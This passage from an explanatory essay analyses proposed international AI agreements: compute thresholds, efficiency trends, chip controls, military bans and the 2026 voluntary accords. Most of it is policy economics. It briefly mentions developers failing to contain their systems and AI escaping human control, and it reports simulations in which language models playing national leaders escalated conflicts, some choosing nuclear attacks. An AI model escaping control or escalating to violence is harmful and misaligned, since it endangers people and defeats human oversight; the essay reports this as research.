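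These incidents show that developers can't always contain their systems, but not that an AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, which is the claim that would make L enormous. CFCs also did their damage gradually, so governments could act on the first measurements and still limit the harm. If the first unmistakable evidence of AI's danger is the catastrophe itself, that evidence will come too late to support a treaty.

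### What happens as AI gets safer

Better safety methods could undermine an agreement that rests on fear. In the example with L at 1,000, a risk of 20 per cent makes racing alone worth −120. If researchers reduce the risk to 5 per cent, racing alone becomes worth 45, and states that wanted to keep the agreement now want to break it.

If the methods improve further and the risk falls to 2 per cent, both states would rather race together than hold back together, so they no longer need the agreement. The difficult period comes in between, when AI is safe enough to tempt each state to race but still dangerous enough that both would be worse off racing than holding back. An agreement signed while governments were frightened would have to survive that period, when it would need the kind of enforcement used for promises that require states to give up something valuable.

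In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result by treating restraint as a temporary pause. In their model, two AI firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low and slow down to the pace of safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

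In this model, faster safety research makes slowing down more likely because a firm that waits can soon move forward again. In the earlier example, the value of restraint stayed at 3, so safer methods only made racing more attractive. Governments might therefore find a pause easier to keep if they expected safety research to end it within a few years. But even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to. Secrecy makes this worse because the longer a firm can hide its strongest systems, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

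## Could an AI agreement be written so that little is given up?

In past agreements, negotiators have limited what states gave up by choosing carefully what to forbid. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit, but not the conventional weapons that American planners thought they might want. European countries could make much of their first cut in CFCs by giving up CFC spray cans. An AI agreement could likewise forbid only the most dangerous systems. How much states gave up would then depend on how much of AI's value comes from the systems still allowed.

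### What the proposals would forbid

Most proposals limit the computing power that developers may use to train an AI, because nobody can reliably tell what an AI can do until it is trained. Computing power, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, is easier to predict because it depends on how many chips there are, how fast they work and how long they run. Some laws already use such thresholds, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that the proposals generally set lower ones.

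One of the strictest proposals comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The agreement they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, and smaller runs would need no approval. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

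People could keep using any model that existed when the agreement took effect, but could retrain it only slightly. Specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain legal, and an international technical body could allow larger training runs for medicine or self-driving cars. But the draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. The drafters acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up some beneficial AI and the American lead.

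In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations, which no system had reached when the essay appeared in March 2025. A second cap would limit an AI system's speed to roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Aguirre expects these caps to prevent superintelligence but not every dangerous system, so companies would also be liable for any harm from AI that is highly capable, works across many subjects and acts on its own. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of those properties or stays under close human control.

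A much narrower agreement could forbid a single military use. Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states might agree on specific cases. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders give up almost nothing by agreeing to this, because they can still take advice from AI and have good reason not to let it decide. In simulations described by Fujimoto and Benz, five language models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks.

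Countries would give up more by banning weapons that choose their own targets. An enemy can jam the radio link that a remotely operated drone depends on, but a drone that picks its own target can keep going without one. Wan and colleagues suggest that concerned states write such a treaty without waiting for the largest military powers, as with the ban on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed but the United States, Russia and China did not. Members of a treaty like that give up little, partly because the countries with the most to give up stay out.

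A ban on weapons that act without human control could also miss much of the harm. Wan and colleagues describe an American missile strike that destroyed an Iranian school in February 2026. According to an investigation they cite, the likely cause was AI targeting software that still listed the school as a military site. People were nominally in charge of the strike, so the ban might not have applied.

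| Proposal | What it would forbid | Best permitted substitute | Likely forgone value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | New general AI above a low limit, and research to make AI more capable | Existing models and specialised AI | Most of the gains expected from future general AI |
| Aguirre | Superintelligence, with heavy liability for highly autonomous general AI | Powerful tools under human control | Gains that depend on replacing skilled workers |
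| Ban on autonomous weapons | Weapons that choose targets without a human | Remotely operated weapons | Moderate, and higher where enemies jam radio links |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Letting AI decide to launch | AI advice to human leaders | Almost none |

The two military bans would require giving up little, but they wouldn't restrain frontier AI, because developers could still train ever stronger AI for everything else.

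### How good is the substitute?

Suppose that unrestricted AI would add one percentage point to a country's annual growth, making its output about 10 per cent larger after ten years. If permitted AI delivered 90 per cent of that gain, the country would give up 1 per cent of its output in the tenth year, a smaller share than Britain seems to have paid to stay out of the slave trade. If permitted AI delivered only 30 per cent of the gain, the country would give up 7 per cent. The cost would be lower than Britain's only if permitted AI delivered more than about 82 per cent of the gain.

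Aguirre thinks people might lose "surprisingly little" by doing without more autonomous systems. Most firms still make little use of the AI they have, so existing models could yield much more. Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought GPT-4 and the Claude models of its time could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" without larger models.

Some of the most impressive AI is specialised and needs little computing power. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took a little over 10²⁰ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Developers could train a similar system under the MIRI draft without asking permission, and biologists and chemists could use such tools to speed up their work.

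But the largest forecasts assume that AI will replace skilled people rather than help them. Aguirre says AI companies could win a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. A chemist who has to direct every step limits how fast the work can go, however good the tools are. An agreement that keeps humans in charge of the work would therefore forbid the automation that produces explosive growth in economists' models. If output would otherwise grow by 30 per cent a year, such an agreement would give up much of that growth, even if it allowed excellent tools.

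The most valuable tools are close to what the agreement would forbid. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general AI that cannot easily be made autonomous. Governments could keep more of AI's value by permitting systems that could be made autonomous, but they would then have to check how millions of people used them.

Under the MIRI draft, existing models stay legal, so the substitute for newer ones improves with each year that states wait to sign. States would therefore seem to give up less by signing later, but the permitted models could also be more dangerous. The draft mostly controls training, and the drafters warn that once a model can do catastrophic harm or automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well. In August 2025 they didn't think existing models could do much to help create superintelligence, but more than a year of rapid progress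 may have changed that.

Another argument that states would give up little is that they would be postponing the benefits, not losing them. Aguirre points out that people can still build stronger AI later, once they know how to do it safely. But delay would reduce the value of those benefits. If AI would bring a steady benefit every year for ever, then at an interest rate of 5 per cent, getting it ten years late would lose about 39 per cent of its present value, and getting it thirty years late about 77 per cent. The MIRI drafters think a halt might have to last decades. Aguirre accepts that slower cures for disease would be "a real cost", and patients who died in the meantime would never receive those cures.

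### Keeping the chips

A good substitute makes an agreement easier to enforce, even if cheating alone is worth just as much as before. In the earlier example of a costly promise, mutual restraint was worth 3 per period and cheating alone 20, and the promise survived only two periods of undetected cheating. If permitted AI raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 10, the promise survives twelve such periods, because a cheat gains less over restraint and loses more when restraint ends.

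However, a country could also use the computers that run permitted AI to break the agreement. The MIRI draft lets countries keep their AI chips in monitored data centres and go on making new ones, so a government could seize its own data centres and start prohibited training at once. The drafters estimate that if countries instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild.

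The same example can show whether keeping the chips is worth the risk. If other states respond after one period, the promise worth 3 fails once a cheat has more than about a 6 per cent chance of gaining a permanent lead before they respond. The promise worth 10 holds until that chance reaches about 45 per cent. On these invented figures, states should keep the chips even if doing so raises the chance of a successful breakout from 5 per cent to 30, but not if it raises it to 60. Nobody knows the real chances, which would depend heavily on how quickly inspectors noticed that a government had taken over its data centres.

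### Why a fixed limit wears out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The MIRI draft uses an older estimate of threefold a year, though MIRI acknowledges that recent data point to a much faster trend.

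The difference matters because the gains compound. The table assumes steady progress from the day an agreement takes effect.

| Five years later | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations originally needed to match a new run of 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |
| New limit that would hold capability at the level of the original 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
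| Chips needed for a project that originally took 10,000 | About 41 | Between 1 and 2 |

Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer who obeyed MIRI's limit could, in under four years, build what Aguirre's was originally meant to stop.

Cheating would also become harder to detect. The MIRI draft lets people keep groups of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. A project that needed 10,000 chips at the start would fit within that allowance after about three and a half years. Falling hardware prices make this worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before.

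Meanwhile, states would give up more each year by obeying the limit, because the forbidden training runs would produce increasingly capable models. The permitted models would improve too, but the last improvements needed to replace a skilled worker may be worth more than all the earlier ones. If so, states that stopped just short of that point would have the most to gain by cheating.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit each year, but the limit would soon restrict the specialised AI that was supposed to be the substitute. After five years of sixfold annual progress, it would have to be about 10²⁰ operations, roughly what AlphaFold needed. Exemptions could protect known medical tools, but officials would have to examine every new project to decide whether it was harmless.

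The MIRI draft would restrict research to stop algorithmic progress, although it calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea". If that worked, a fixed limit could last much longer. But states would give up the benefits of more efficient AI, and inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as chips. The draft argues that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The looser agreement that Finke discusses would let algorithms improve, so states would give up less at first, but the agreement would become ineffective sooner.

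These projections may be too pessimistic. Developers test new methods on large numbers of chips, so a cap on computing power might slow efficiency gains without a ban on research. Average gains on tests also don't show that one or two chips could ever train a dangerous AI. But progress can also be faster than average. The drafters cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

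### Borrowing from the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol made its own later cuts cheaper by giving companies a reason to invent substitutes. A limit on computing power would also encourage invention, and Aguirre expects companies to put more effort into improving small models. But some of that research would undermine the limit, because a small model that matches a forbidden one is just as dangerous, whereas a better coolant can replace a CFC without harming the ozone layer. Negotiators could try to steer companies towards specialised tools and better safety methods by approving those projects quickly.

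An AI agreement could partly copy the ozone treaty's adjustable limits. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. Either country could therefore block a lasting change, whereas the ozone treaty can bind a reluctant party by a two-thirds vote. Each tightening would probably require giving up more than the last, so a country that accepted the first limit might well veto the next.

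Leaving the agreement would be harder than leaving most of the older treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that a country would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. This protects the remaining members, but it also means that a country gives up more by signing. The United States insisted on a way out of the Antarctic mining ban even though nobody had found the minerals it was giving up, so it would probably demand a way out of an AI agreement too.

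Trade limits look more promising, because a few companies control the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. Under the MIRI draft, countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, much as countries outside the ozone treaty lost access to CFCs. The threat would be credible, because members would fear being overtaken by outsiders. But it would work best on countries that can't make their own chips. It would do little to keep the United States or China in the agreement, which the two would have to enforce together.

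Payments have the same weakness. Members could offer access to permitted AI, and the computers to run it, to poorer countries, which would give up little because few of them could build a frontier system anyway. But there is no richer country to compensate the United States. In the earlier example of one percentage point of extra growth, the United States would give up $4.2 trillion in the tenth year, about 13,000 times the yearly budget of the fund that helps countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals.

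### The restraint adopted so far

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reuters reported in December that the companies have until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

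The Accord has very little depth as a restraint on frontier AI. On the day it was signed, Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some companies may have to change how they check their systems, which could make accidents less likely. Auditors who learn to inspect AI companies could also make a later limit easier to enforce. But unlike the first ozone limits, the Accord gives companies no reason to look for a substitute.

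Anthropic has gone further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and safety. Smaller-scale research would continue. The company probably gave up little, because it could keep selling its existing models, which bring in about $9 billion every six weeks at its October rate. The delay put at risk only the additional sales from a newer model.

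In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7 per cent of the delay. One would expect a small effect when a single company delays one stage of its work while its own research and its rivals' training continue. If every leading developer had stopped both training and research for six weeks, the postponement would probably have been much closer to six weeks, but each would have needed a way to check that the others had stopped.
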